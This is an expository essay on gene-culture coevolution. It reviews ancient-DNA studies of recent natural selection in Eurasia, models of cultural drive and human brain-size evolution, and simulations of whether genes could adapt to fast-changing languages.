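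Migration was the researchers' main problem. When herders from the steppe moved into Europe about 4,500 years ago, they contributed 40 to 80 per cent of the DNA in many populations, and almost every allele changed in frequency whether or not it was useful. David Reich, the study's senior author, described the solution to the interviewer Dwarkesh in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. The researchers treated ancient West Eurasia as many small populations, each fairly isolated for a few hundred years between migrations. An allele might become slightly more common in one of them by chance, but selection is the likelier explanation if it became more common in most of them.

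For each variant, they fitted the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

where *p* is the allele's frequency in the population in which a person lived, *t* is the date and *α* is a constant. The term *g* accounts for ancestry and takes similar values for genetically similar people. The test is whether adding a steady trend, *st*, predicts the allele's frequency better than ancestry alone. The researchers measured time in units of two generations, so their *s* is about twice the *s* in the simple sweep formula.

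The researchers then had to decide how strong a trend counted as evidence. The usual method divides *s* by its standard error to get *Z* and accepts only values beyond about 5.45, a strict threshold that allows for millions of tests. But the median *Z*² was 4.75 times what chance should produce. Geneticists often treat such inflation as error and scale down every result until the median matches what chance would produce. That correction assumes that selection has not affected most of the genome, which the researchers wanted to test.

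Akbari and colleagues instead used associations with 452 traits in living people from UK Biobank. An allele that selection favoured must have some effect, so it is more likely than a random allele to affect a measured trait. Variants with a larger *Z* were more likely to be associated with at least one trait, up to a *Z* of 8.23, where the rate levelled off at about 5.2 times the rate for random variants. If many of the remaining signals had been false, a stricter threshold would have removed more of them and the rate would have kept rising. The researchers therefore set the threshold at 8.23 and estimated that over 99 per cent of the signals beyond it are real. In simulations of European history, associations with traits rose in this way only when the simulations included directional selection.

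Colbran and colleagues, who scaled their results by the median, found only 24 signals of selection in Europe. They report that different studies rank variants similarly and that the number of signals depends mainly on where each study sets its threshold. Scaling by the median would have raised Akbari and colleagues' threshold to a *Z* of about 11.9. The levelling-off is a good but indirect reason to prefer the lower threshold they used. Colbran and colleagues agree that many more variants were probably under weak selection, but they consider it unresolved how accurately anyone can identify them.

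### Hundreds of alleles, but 2 per cent of the change

Akbari and colleagues found 479 separate loci (places in the genome) that passed their threshold. No single earlier study had found more than 21. Outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes, the median *s* was 0.86 per cent. An allele with that advantage would rise from 10 to about 33 per cent in 10,000 years.

About 7,000 more loci passed a looser threshold at which about half the signals should be real. The researchers therefore estimate that selection acted on at least 3,800 loci. Hawks calculates that this would correspond to about one protein-coding gene in six, close to the 2007 estimate of one in seven. Of the 38 loci outside the HLA region that previous studies had reported, 20 did not pass under the new method, mostly because those studies had not fully corrected for migration.

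Even so, Akbari and colleagues attribute only 2.16 per cent of the change in allele frequencies to directional selection. Simon and Coop (2024), in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift*, had reached a similar figure with a different method. It uses the fact that selection and migration can push an allele the same way in successive periods, while the direction of drift in one period doesn't affect its direction in the next. In ancient DNA from Bohemia, migration accounted for about 90 per cent of the change over some 2,500 years. After subtracting the effect of migration, they found no sign of selection across the genome, either there or in a longer series from Britain. But in the British data, allele frequencies had changed more in the parts of the genome where selection on neighbouring genes should have the largest effect. From this, they estimated selection's share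 at about 3 per cent.

Kasser and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that researchers give selection too much weight. That is fair for the genome as a whole. But many variants have little or no effect on the body, and migration and drift change their frequencies too, so two per cent of all the change could include much of the change that affected survival.

People with two copies of one allele are 19 times as likely to have coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity, yet the allele rose in frequency from about zero to 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years, long after people in the region had begun to eat wheat. The researchers suspect that it protected against infection. Another allele, which gives people with two copies complete resistance to HIV, rose from 2 to 8 per cent between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago. That is too early to have been caused by the medieval Black Death, which geneticists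 once proposed as the explanation. A third allele, which greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies, rose to about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 3 per cent, perhaps because tuberculosis had become common.

Reversals like this help explain why so few sweeps finish. About a third of the alleles that selection favoured are the original versions that existed before the mutation. Another third are mutations roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had always favoured them as strongly as it has recently. Selection on both groups must have changed over time. At most a third look like classic sweeps of new mutations that are still under way. This weakens one part of the 2007 argument, because a larger population supplies more new mutations but doesn't explain why selection began to favour old alleles.

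Ancient DNA also provides direct evidence that selection on alleles affecting immunity and metabolism was stronger in the Bronze Age, which began about 5,000 years ago, than in earlier periods. Larger populations, new diets and closer contact with livestock are plausible reasons. However, the comparison groups the first farmers with earlier foragers, so it does not show whether selection intensified when farming began.

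### Immunity and metabolism compared with mind and behaviour

To compare kinds of traits, Akbari and colleagues calculated the share of each trait's heritability that comes from variants under strong selection, then divided it by the share of all variants in the genome that are under strong selection. A result of 1 means that selection was no more common among variants that affect the trait than among others. The last column below shows how strong the evidence is, in standard errors, that selection became stronger in the Bronze Age. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

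| Kind of trait | Enrichment | 95% interval | Increase in the Bronze Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, immune and inflammatory | 5.7 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Cardiometabolic | 2.1 | 1.3 to 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Life history and reproduction | 1.9 | 0.9 to 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Behavioural | 1.2 | 0.99 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.1 | −0.6 |

*Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system*, a follow-up study, concludes that selection made immune responses stronger. This is what one would expect if crowding and livestock exposed people to more infections. According to the paper's introduction, alleles that help people survive infections may also make them more prone to diseases caused by the immune system itself.

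Polygenic scores suggest that traits that steer culture changed along with genes for digestion and disease resistance. This counts against the narrower version of the escape claim, which the table alone seems to support. Akbari and colleagues calculated scores from 563 studies of living people and estimated how far each had moved in 10,000 years, after correcting for ancestry. Measured in standard deviations of each score among modern people, the score for body fat fell by 1.04 and the score for schizophrenia by 0.74. The score for results on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 (with a standard error of 0.12), the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. These three rose mostly before about 2,000 years ago and have changed little since.

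Both results can be true because behavioural traits depend on so many alleles. Suppose a score consists of 1,000 alleles with equal effects, each at a frequency of 50 per cent. The average score rises by 0.74 standard deviations if each allele rises to just 50.8 per cent. Over 10,000 years, that requires an *s* of about 0.02 per cent on the study's scale. The typical standard error for a common allele is 0.17 per cent, nearly nine times as large, so the test has almost no chance of detecting any one of them. But if the errors are independent, averaging over 1,000 alleles divides the standard error by about 32, and the average *s* is then about three and a half times its standard error.

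The real data fit this explanation. The researchers had to leave out between 449 and 1,056 loci to make the trends in the three scores for test results, schooling and income disappear, and 825 for schizophrenia. In contrast, a single gene accounts for 52 per cent of the change in the score for skin colour.

A rise of 0.74 in the score predicts a rise of less than 0.74 standard deviations in test results. If the score captured a tenth of the variation in test results, those alleles would raise the expected result by about 0.23 standard deviations, and only among people living in conditions like those of the volunteers in the original studies.

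### Whether the trends in the scores are real

The most serious technical objection is population stratification, in which differences in ancestry coincide with differences in circumstances. If people with more steppe ancestry now tend to live in richer regions and stay in school longer, a study of schooling would give weight to alleles that merely indicate steppe ancestry. A score built from those alleles would then rise when steppe herders arrived in Europe, even if none of the alleles affected learning. Gusev argues in The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* that this problem is especially severe for education and socioeconomic status.

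The results can be misleading if researchers don't correct for ancestry. When Akbari and colleagues ignored ancestry, the score for height showed a trend with a probability of 7 in 10¹⁵⁹ of arising by chance. Once they corrected for ancestry, the trend was no longer significant (*P* = 0.21).

They made two further checks on the schooling result. The first used weights from studies of East Asians, because ancestry differences among East Asians are unrelated to those among ancient Europeans. The upward trend remained, with *P* below 0.0001 in all three versions of the test. The second used weights from comparisons within families. Which of a parent's alleles a child receives is random, so differences between siblings can't reflect differences in ancestry between families. The trend pointed the same way, but the evidence was much weaker, with *P* between 0.016 and 0.029, and none of these values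 would be significant after allowing for the 34 traits in that analysis. Weak results are unsurprising because the family studies were small. The East Asian check makes it unlikely that stratification produced the whole trend, though stratification could still have exaggerated the trend's size.

The method might also mistake other kinds of selection for directional selection. Stabilising selection, which favours people near the average, also changes allele frequencies as it removes variation. Akbari and colleagues reply that this takes at least 10,000 generations for an allele of typical effect, whereas their data cover only a few hundred. Selection against harmful mutations can produce temporary trends in neighbouring DNA, but the researchers calculate that these last only 10 to 20 generations. Neither process produced false signals in their simulations.

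Colbran and colleagues' results for body shape are harder to reconcile with those of Akbari and colleagues, who found that the score for waist-to-hip ratio fell by 0.76 standard deviations. Colbran and colleagues found strong stabilising selection on the same trait in women, both in Europe and elsewhere, because the relevant alleles had changed even less than ancestry would predict. They counted only the alleles with the strongest evidence of an effect, while Akbari and colleagues included many weaker ones, so the two tests may have measured different things. But the disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on a trend in any single score. Colbran and colleagues did not test any cognitive trait.

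### What selection was favouring

Even if the trends are real, it isn't clear which traits selection acted on. Nobody in Bronze Age Europe had a household income in the modern sense, and few people could read. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* warns that the results do not mean Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier. Hawks says a score may not work in ancient populations at all. Many of the alleles in it have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited today with alleles that do, and those combinations may have been different in the past.

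Several of Akbari and colleagues' own results make a simple story about intelligence less likely:

- Alleles that go with higher test scores, more schooling and higher income overlap heavily with alleles that go with less body fat and a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Selection on metabolism could therefore have raised all three scores even if learning ability made no difference to survival.
- The score for brain volume had no trend, although brain volume and schooling share some of their genetic basis.
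- When the researchers split the schooling score into a cognitive part and a part for everything else that keeps people in school, both had risen, and they could not detect a difference between them.

The overlap with metabolism could also mean that selection on behaviour changed body fat. Selection has not always favoured higher genetic scores for schooling, since people with higher scores had fewer children in twentieth-century Iceland.

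Other studies looked at more specific abilities. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* compared the genetic scores of 3,244 ancient West Eurasians with how long ago they lived. The score for general cognition rose over about 20,000 years, but a part of it linked to language stayed flat (*P* = 0.71). That part came from stretches of DNA that had changed quickly earlier in human evolution. The samples probably overlap with Akbari and colleagues', so the rise in general cognition does not independently confirm their result. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill* tested 104 variants associated with dyslexia and found no overall trend over 15,000 years. Most people could not read until very recently, so selection would have had little opportunity to act on reading difficulties themselves.

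There is now fairly good evidence that the frequencies of alleles affecting the brain and behaviour shifted in a consistent direction after farming began. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that only digestion and disease resistance evolved. But to refute the claim that the traits steering culture stayed the same, researchers would need to show that selection favoured those alleles for their effects on learning or social behaviour, which polygenic scores can't establish.

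### The same pattern in East Asia

People in China took up farming independently of people in the Near East, so East Asia offers a partial test of whether the new way of life caused the selection. *Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, by Barton, Rohland and colleagues, applied the same method to 1,862 ancient people from eastern Eurasia. It found 40 loci under selection, again with a particularly strong effect on immune and cardiometabolic traits. The number is smaller partly because the sample is smaller.

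Selection in West Eurasia and East Asia was highly correlated, both for individual alleles and for complex traits. The main exception was skin colour. West Eurasians became lighter within the past 10,000 years, while most of the lightening in East Asians happened earlier. The correlation fits a cultural explanation, because ways of life changed similarly in both regions at roughly the same time. But a warming climate in both regions, or diseases spreading between them, could also explain the shared changes. Barton and colleagues come from the same research group as Akbari and colleagues, so any flaw in the method might affect both studies.

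Colbran and colleagues, using a separate method, also found evidence of shared selection. The variants with the best evidence of selection in Europe tended to show signs of it in East Asia, South Asia and the Americas too. They did not in Africa, where the test had the least power. DNA decays faster in hot climates, so there are far fewer ancient genomes from Africa. In 2007, Hawks and his colleagues thought strong selection had begun somewhat earlier in Africa than in Europe or East Asia because African populations had grown earlier. If that is right, the increase in selection began among foragers, long before farming.

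## Whether culture drove the growth of the human brain

Brains in the human lineage tripled in size over about four million years, and most of that growth took place long before the period that ancient genomes cover. Researchers therefore have to work from skulls, stone tools, living primates and simulations.

According to *Man the Fat Hunter*, a large brain takes 20 to 25 per cent of an adult's energy and 70 to 75 per cent of a newborn's. It also makes birth more difficult. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the brain's growth, and large brains must have brought some benefit that outweighed these disadvantages. One possible benefit is the ability to learn from others.

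### Cultural drive and the cultural brain

In the 1980s the biochemist Allan Wilson proposed that when animals copy one another, natural selection favours bigger brains, an idea known as cultural drive. When a useful habit spreads by copying, the best copiers gain most from it. If they leave more offspring, later generations copy better and keep more habits alive, so they have more worth copying. Laland developed the idea in his 2017 book *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*. Markov and Markov (2020) simulated the process in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* and found that it can become self-reinforcing in a social species that occasionally invents useful but mentally demanding behaviours. This is more likely when some of the behaviours benefit the individual and others benefit the group.

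In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose more broadly that brains evolved to store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal works it out alone or learns it from others. Their second hypothesis, about humans, is that under narrow conditions socially learned knowledge accumulates, and growth in knowledge and growth in brain size then drive each other. Either hypothesis could be true without the other.

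Their simulation starts with 50 groups of 10 individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. Each individual has one parent, from whom it inherits four traits, with occasional mutations:

- the size of its brain
- its chance of learning from others instead of alone
- its chance of learning from adults other than its parent
- its ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults

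In the main runs, everyone starts with a small brain, no knowledge and no tendency to learn from others. Knowledge is a single number that cannot exceed brain size. An individual who learns alone acquires an amount that depends on its brain size. One who learns from somebody else gets, on average, a fraction *τ* of what that person knows. The young first learn either alone or from their parent, and then have a second chance to learn, either alone or from other adults.

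After some individuals have moved between groups, each one dies before reproducing with probability

*d* = (*b*² / 10,000) × exp(−*λa* / *b*)

where *b* is brain size, *a* is knowledge and *λ* is how much knowledge helps survival. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25 per cent chance of dying. If *λ* is 1 and the brain is full, the chance falls to 9 per cent. Groups with more knowledge can also support more members, and in most runs knowledgeable individuals have more offspring.

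Most runs ended with animals that learned mainly by themselves. The researchers counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than one chance in a thousand of acquiring the group's average knowledge alone. Whether a species met this criterion depended most on how accurately individuals copied (*τ*). Unless discoveries or lucky mistakes replace what is lost, knowledge that passes through ten learners in a row shrinks to a fifth of the original amount if *τ* is 0.85, but only to nine tenths if *τ* is 0.99. Cumulative culture needed a *τ* close to 1 when a run began with individual learners, but only about 0.85 when it began with social learners.

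Individual learning also had to be moderately good, because poor learning produced little worth copying and excellent learning left little reason to copy. The environment had to reward knowledge well. Finally, knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than others. When they had many more, selection quickly produced large-brained individual learners, and those populations often died out.

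The simulation shows that the feedback is possible, but it assumes part of what it is meant to explain. In the model, knowledge cannot exceed brain size, so a species can't accumulate much of it without growing a bigger brain. Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge that real people can divide knowledge among specialists. They also fix the accuracy of copying within each run, although cultural drive is supposed to improve it. They suspect that accuracy would have increased if they had let it evolve.

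### The evidence from living primates

Muthukrishna and colleagues then treated the outcome of each run as a species and compared correlations across these simulated species with those across real primates. A simulated species counts as a social learner if it learns from others more than half the time.

| Correlation between | Simulated social learners | Simulated individual learners | Primates |
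|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size and group size | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.48 to 0.61 |
| Brain size and social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 | 0.69 |
| Brain size and length of youth | 0.17 | −0.53 | 0.61 |
| Group size and length of youth | 0.22 | −0.21 | 0.57 |

All four correlations are positive in both primates and simulated social learners, but this is weaker support than it looks, because other researchers had already published the primate figures and the first two comparisons are nearly the same. Field researchers count instances of social learning, so Muthukrishna and colleagues imitated those counts by multiplying each simulated species' reliance on social learning by its group size. Among social learners, the resulting measure correlates at 0.98 with group size.

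The results for length of youth fit primates poorly. In the simulation, length of youth correlates positively with brain size only if the sample includes species that depend almost entirely on social learning, as humans do. Among species that rely on it moderately, such as chimpanzees and capuchins, the correlation is −0.08, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers warn, however, that their measure of youth is closer to adolescence than to the whole juvenile period. The hypothesis does better at explaining why brain size correlates with group size in primates but not in hoofed mammals or carnivores, which learn less from one another.

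The correlation of 0.69 between brain size and social learning comes from Simon Reader and Laland, who in 2002 counted published reports of social learning in different primates. Scientists have watched chimpanzees far more than most monkeys, so they have had more chances to see chimpanzees copy others. Reader and Laland adjusted their counts for this difference in research effort, but no adjustment can recover social learning that nobody observed.

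Shared ancestry is a more serious problem because closely related species tend to resemble one another in both brain size and behaviour. Several large-brained apes may therefore represent one evolutionary change that the analysis counts more than once. Allowing for ancestry reduces the correlation between brain size and social learning from 0.69 to 0.36, so brain size accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in social learning, down from 48 per cent.

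The correlation also doesn't show whether larger brains or social learning came first. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, point out that brains may have grown for some other reason and then allowed animals to live in larger groups or more variable environments. Larger brains could likewise have allowed more social learning. Diet and sociality are also possible explanations for brain size. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, found that primate brain size was consistently associated with ecology, especially diet, and found some evidence for an association with sociality. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, also found effects of diet and sociality.

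### Food and fire

In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that a better diet had freed energy for a larger brain. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and an animal that eats richer food can manage with a smaller gut. Key dates the reduction of the human gut to about 2.0 to 1.8 million years ago, when *Homo erectus* was appearing with a larger brain and smaller teeth.

Cooking would have helped by making food softer, but Key considers the evidence for it convincing only from about 780,000 years ago. People may have used fire earlier, between 1.5 and 1.0 million years ago. Either cooking began long before the convincing evidence for it, or something else improved the diet first. Cutting and pounding food with stone tools is a plausible candidate, since it reduces the work of chewing both meat and plants.

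People learn cooking and butchery from one another, so this explanation still gives culture a role. But easily obtained energy doesn't explain why the energy went into brains rather than, say, into having more children. Larger brains must also have been useful. In Key's version of the argument, better tools brought better food, which supported larger brains, which made more complex foraging possible.

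Some fossil evidence fits this. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will, Krapp and colleagues (2021) compared fossils from the last million years with reconstructions of past climates. According to Key, they found larger brains in unproductive steppe and grassland, and they attribute the difference to more frequent and complex hunting of large animals. But perhaps only populations that already had large brains could live there.

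### Who or what the brain was competing against

*Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* explains that social competition is the main alternative to culture as a runaway process that could have driven brain growth. If people succeed by outwitting one another, each increase in cleverness raises the standard for everyone else, and this process need not stop.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tested this idea by calculating how large a brain natural selection would favour, given the energy a brain uses. In their model, a female divides her energy at each age among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain lets her acquire skills that bring in more energy. She uses these skills in four kinds of challenge: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another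 individual, and with a partner against another pair. The researchers tried different mixtures of these challenges to find the one that produced the brain and body of a modern woman.

The best mixture was 60 per cent ecological challenges, which individuals faced alone against nature, 30 per cent cooperative challenges and 10 per cent competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. These figures do not measure how much each challenge contributed to brain growth, since cooperation made brains smaller by letting individuals rely on their partners' skills. Competition between individuals either produced large brains in bodies that were too small or made energy so hard to obtain that females stopped growing and reproduced early. In this model, ecological challenges drove brain growth, and the social challenges in the best mixture limited it.

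Learning is still essential, because human-sized brains evolved in the model only when the returns to learning diminished slowly, so that a young forager who already had some skills could still gain a lot by acquiring more. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture might have made this possible, since a community's stock of knowledge gives its members more to learn. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the study, McElreath (2018) calls the method a major advance but notes that the connection with culture is speculative because the model does not include cultural dynamics.

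The close match to human brain and body size is not strong evidence either, because the researchers chose the three independent numbers that define the mixture of challenges to fit just two measurements, adult brain size and adult body size. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have since compared a later version of the model with the fossil record. By their rough conversion into years, *Homo heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size in the model about a million years too early. The modelled brain of *Homo habilis* also fluctuates between 400 and almost 1,000 grams, which they consider very unlikely.

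That later version, *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024), follows the genes as they change over time. In the model, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms over about 150,000 generations. González-Forero concludes that selection directly favoured a greater number of mature ovarian follicles, which determine fertility in the model, and not a larger brain. The brain grew because alleles that increased brain growth also led to more follicles later in life.

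The model uses "direct" in a narrow sense, so this result does not refute the cultural brain hypothesis. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility proportional to the number of follicles, so selection could directly favour only follicles. Once indirect effects are included, selection at first favoured larger brains at every age. In the model, alleles for larger brains spread because their carriers had more offspring, and a brain could help only through the skills it made possible. González-Forero also says that the model shows how the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

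### When tools became too complex for one inventor

If accumulated culture drove the growth of the brain, it should have appeared before most of that growth. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of accumulated culture by counting the steps needed to make a stone tool. A sharp flake from Ethiopia, about 2.6 million years old, took three steps, according to Scientific American, while a blade made in Finland around 10,000 years ago took 19.

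Paige and Perreault estimated what toolmakers can do without cumulative culture by looking at tools used by other primates, flaking by inexperienced people and randomised flaking (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). They then examined 62 ways of making tools from 57 sites. Tools took two to four steps to make until 1.8 million years ago, according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology*. Over the next 1.2 million years the maximum rose to seven, and by about 600,000 years ago it had reached 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that toolmakers were by then relying on knowledge that had built up over generations.

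Most of the growth of the brain had already happened by the time stone tools became too complex for one person to invent. González-Forero and Gardner give average female brain weights of 0.60 kilograms for *Homo habilis*, 1.16 for *Homo heidelbergensis* and 1.31 for modern humans. According to González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, *heidelbergensis* reached its typical brain size about 600,000 years ago. By then, about four fifths of the increase from *habilis* to modern humans had taken place. These species may not form a single line of descent, and the averages come from few fossils, but better data are unlikely to show that the complex tools came before most of the growth.

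Cumulative culture may be older than the stone tools suggest. Wooden tools rarely survive, and knowledge of plants or animal tracks leaves no objects to count. A tool that takes few steps to make may still be hard to make well. Still, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence to the same broad period, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. It cites late hand-axes and stone tips fixed to wooden handles, both of which are hard to learn to make just by watching.

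Ordinary culture is certainly much older. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, found no gap in the record of early African tools long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make them. Wilson's version of cultural drive requires only habits worth copying, so it could have operated throughout this period. The stronger hypothesis, that accumulating knowledge set off the growth of the brain, fits the dates badly and can explain at most the last part of that growth.

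### Whether brains have shrunk since

Muthukrishna and colleagues cite evidence that human brains have become smaller over the last 10,000 to 20,000 years, though bodies have become smaller too. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated the decline to only about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people could manage with smaller brains once societies stored knowledge collectively and shared decisions. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data in 2022 and found no such decline. They objected that few of the skulls came from the crucial period, and that complex societies arose at different times in different parts of the world.

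Akbari and colleagues found no trend in a polygenic score for brain volume, which also counts against a recent decline. But the score captures only part of the genetic variation, and poorer nutrition could make brains smaller without any genetic change.

The simulations don't settle the matter. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation, brains shrink for a while when social learners replace individual learners, because copying gives them knowledge that others had to work out. The researchers suggest that something similar might explain a recent decline. But by then people had depended on learning from one another for hundreds of thousands of years, so the timing doesn't fit. González-Forero's model also produces a small decline of about 20 grams, but it happens roughly 180,000 years ago.

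If brains did shrink because culture had taken over some of their work, culture would have weakened selection on the organ that makes culture possible. There is currently no good evidence that this happened.

### How much selection the brain needed

Markov and Markov argue that the scale and speed of human brain growth imply positive feedback, but the average speed was very low. The genus *Homo* is about 2.8 million years old, or 100,000 generations of 28 years. Brain mass rose from 0.60 to 1.31 kilograms over that time, or about 7 milligrams per generation. If heritability was 0.5, the breeder's equation implies that parents' brains had to be only 14 milligrams (roughly half the weight of a grain of rice) heavier than their generation's average.

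Brain growth did not clearly speed up once tools became complex. Brains grew by 560 grams over the roughly 79,000 generations from *habilis* to *heidelbergensis*, and by 150 grams over the roughly 21,000 from *heidelbergensis* to modern humans, which is about 7 milligrams per generation in both periods. Neanderthal brains grew about twice as fast after *heidelbergensis*, and averages over such long periods could hide short bursts of rapid change. But weak selection over a long enough time would have been enough to produce the overall rate, without a runaway cultural or social process.

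Even without a runaway process, selection had a long time to shape the capacity for culture while people were already using culture. Stone tools go back nearly 118,000 generations, and brains kept growing for most of that time. Key notes that they grew within species as well as between species. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that genes changed but the traits that steer culture did not, at least before farming. It is much less certain that culture was the main cause. The models that produce human-sized brains all do so by making learning advantageous, but González-Forero's do not specify whether people learned from one another or by themselves. Nobody has yet identified an allele that affects brain size and shown that it spread because it helped its carriers learn from others.

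## Whether language changed too fast for genes

People pass on much of what they know through language, which children also learn from others. Human genes must contribute to this learning, because no other animal has mastered a human language, even when raised among people. It is less clear whether selection adapted people to language as it adapted some of them to milk. Dairying lasted for thousands of years, while words, sounds and grammar keep changing. An allele that makes one feature of a language easier to learn can spread only while the language keeps that feature. Even with a 5 per cent advantage, the allele would need about 2,600 years to rise in frequency from 1 to 50 per cent.

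### Whether brains adapted to languages or languages to brains

The linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that children have an innate Universal Grammar, a set of grammatical principles that hold in every language. One candidate principle limits what a pronoun can refer to. In "John said he won", "he" can mean John, but in "He said John won" it can't. Other rules would apparently work just as well, so linguists call such principles arbitrary.

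In 1990, Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom offered an explanation of why natural selection would favour even arbitrary rules of language. *Language as shaped by the brain* (Christiansen and Chater, 2008) summarises their argument before criticising it. Pinker and Bloom argued that language, like the eye, has many interacting parts that seem designed for a purpose, and that only natural selection can explain such a system. They compared arbitrary rules to the settings of a modem. Many settings would work, but two modems can communicate only if they use the same ones. People genetically inclined towards the rules their neighbours used would have learned them sooner, so selection could have made those rules innate.

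Christiansen and Chater argue that languages adapted to brains instead. Forms that are hard to learn or use tend to disappear, so the ones that survive suit abilities people already had. English speakers, for example, tend to put long phrases after short ones and Japanese speakers do the reverse, but in both languages the preferred order puts less strain on memory.

Experiments show that learning and use can create grammatical structure without genetic change. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, describes studies in which people learned made-up labels for objects, and the labels each person remembered were taught to the next. The languages became simpler until many objects shared a label. When people also had to communicate with the labels, the languages gradually became compositional, meaning that parts of a label stood for parts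 of its meaning, as "jump" and "-ed" do in "jumped". The participants already spoke compositional languages, which may have influenced them. But visual patterns also became more structured when captive baboons passed them from one animal to the next.

### The Baldwin effect

Pinker and Bloom suggested that learned rules could become innate through the Baldwin effect. If learning something improves fitness, selection favours individuals who learn it faster. Over many generations, their descendants need less and less experience to learn it, until they may need none. This is ordinary selection among individuals who differ in what they can learn, and nothing an individual learns alters the genes it passes on.

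Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, used a simulation to show how much difference learning could make. Each organism's brain has 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful, and a combination with 19 correct settings is no better than one with none. Each connection has its own gene, with three alleles: 1 makes the connection, 0 leaves it out, and ? lets the organism try both. An organism keeps trying random settings for its ? connections and stops if it finds the useful combination.

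Without learning, an organism gains no advantage until all 20 alleles are correct, and mating then usually breaks up the correct set. With learning, a partly correct set also helps. An organism with ten correct alleles and ten ? alleles has one chance in 1,024 of success on each try, or about a 62 per cent chance in 1,000 tries. One with 15 correct alleles and five ? alleles needs only 32 tries on average. Selection therefore favours more correct alleles, but it weakens when few ? alleles remain. An organism with three ? alleles needs only about eight tries, so it gains little from having those settings fixed by its genes.

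The model explains how selection could assemble a set of alleles that are useless separately. If each allele is helpful by itself, evolution doesn't need the Baldwin effect. The organism must also be able to recognise the right combination when it finds it. Most importantly for language, the right combination in the model never changes.

### A simulation with a moving target

In 2009 Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen let the target change. Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity*, describe the model in detail and extend it:

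- A language has 20 features, each either + or −.
- Each of 100 individuals has one gene per feature, with a + allele, a − allele or a neutral one.
- Individuals guess each feature until they get it right. Those with a + allele guess + 95 per cent of the time, and those with a neutral allele guess + half the time.
- The half of the population that learns fastest reproduces, and each allele has a 1 per cent chance of mutating.
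- Between generations, each feature has some chance of switching.

If the language never changes, the Baldwin effect is strong. Christiansen, Reali and Chater's *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language* reports a similar simulation in which alleles matching the language took over in 51 generations. This figure is a poor guide to how long the process would take in real populations, because only the faster-learning half of each simulated generation reproduced, which is far stronger selection than anyone has measured on human genes.

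If the language changes slowly, the alleles that match it still become the most common. Above a critical rate of change, neutral alleles predominate instead, because a bias towards an earlier form of the language makes the current form harder to learn. Christiansen and Chater report that selection favoured neutral alleles to some degree even when features changed no more often than genes mutated.

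This result depends heavily on how the model scores mistakes. If *b* is the chance that a biased learner guesses the preferred value, the average number of guesses is 1/*b* when the language matches the bias and 1/(1 − *b*) when it doesn't. With *b* at 0.95, a biased learner needs about 1.05 guesses when the language matches and 20 when it doesn't, compared with 2 for a neutral learner. Because a match saves only about one guess and a mismatch adds 18, a biased allele has to match the language more than 95 per cent of the time to need fewer guesses on average than a neutral allele.

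Genes might slow language change by influencing how the language changes. Christiansen and colleagues tested this in a population where each feature also had a 10 per cent chance of changing at random in each generation. Matching alleles took over only if genes determined at least half of the direction of change, and even then it took 835 generations. Features under that much genetic control would have been largely innate from the start, so the Baldwin effect would have little to explain.

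A feature with a 10 per cent chance of changing each generation lasts about ten generations, or 280 years. Some features of real languages last much longer. English has normally put verbs before objects for more than 600 years. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* reports an objection by Szabolcs Számadó and colleagues that the rate of linguistic change depends on population size and on how often people use a form. They also point out that the immune system copes with fast-changing pathogens. Christiansen and Chater had already argued that this comparison fails because the immune system can add new antibodies without losing old ones, while a bias that helps a child learn one rule makes the opposite rule harder to learn.

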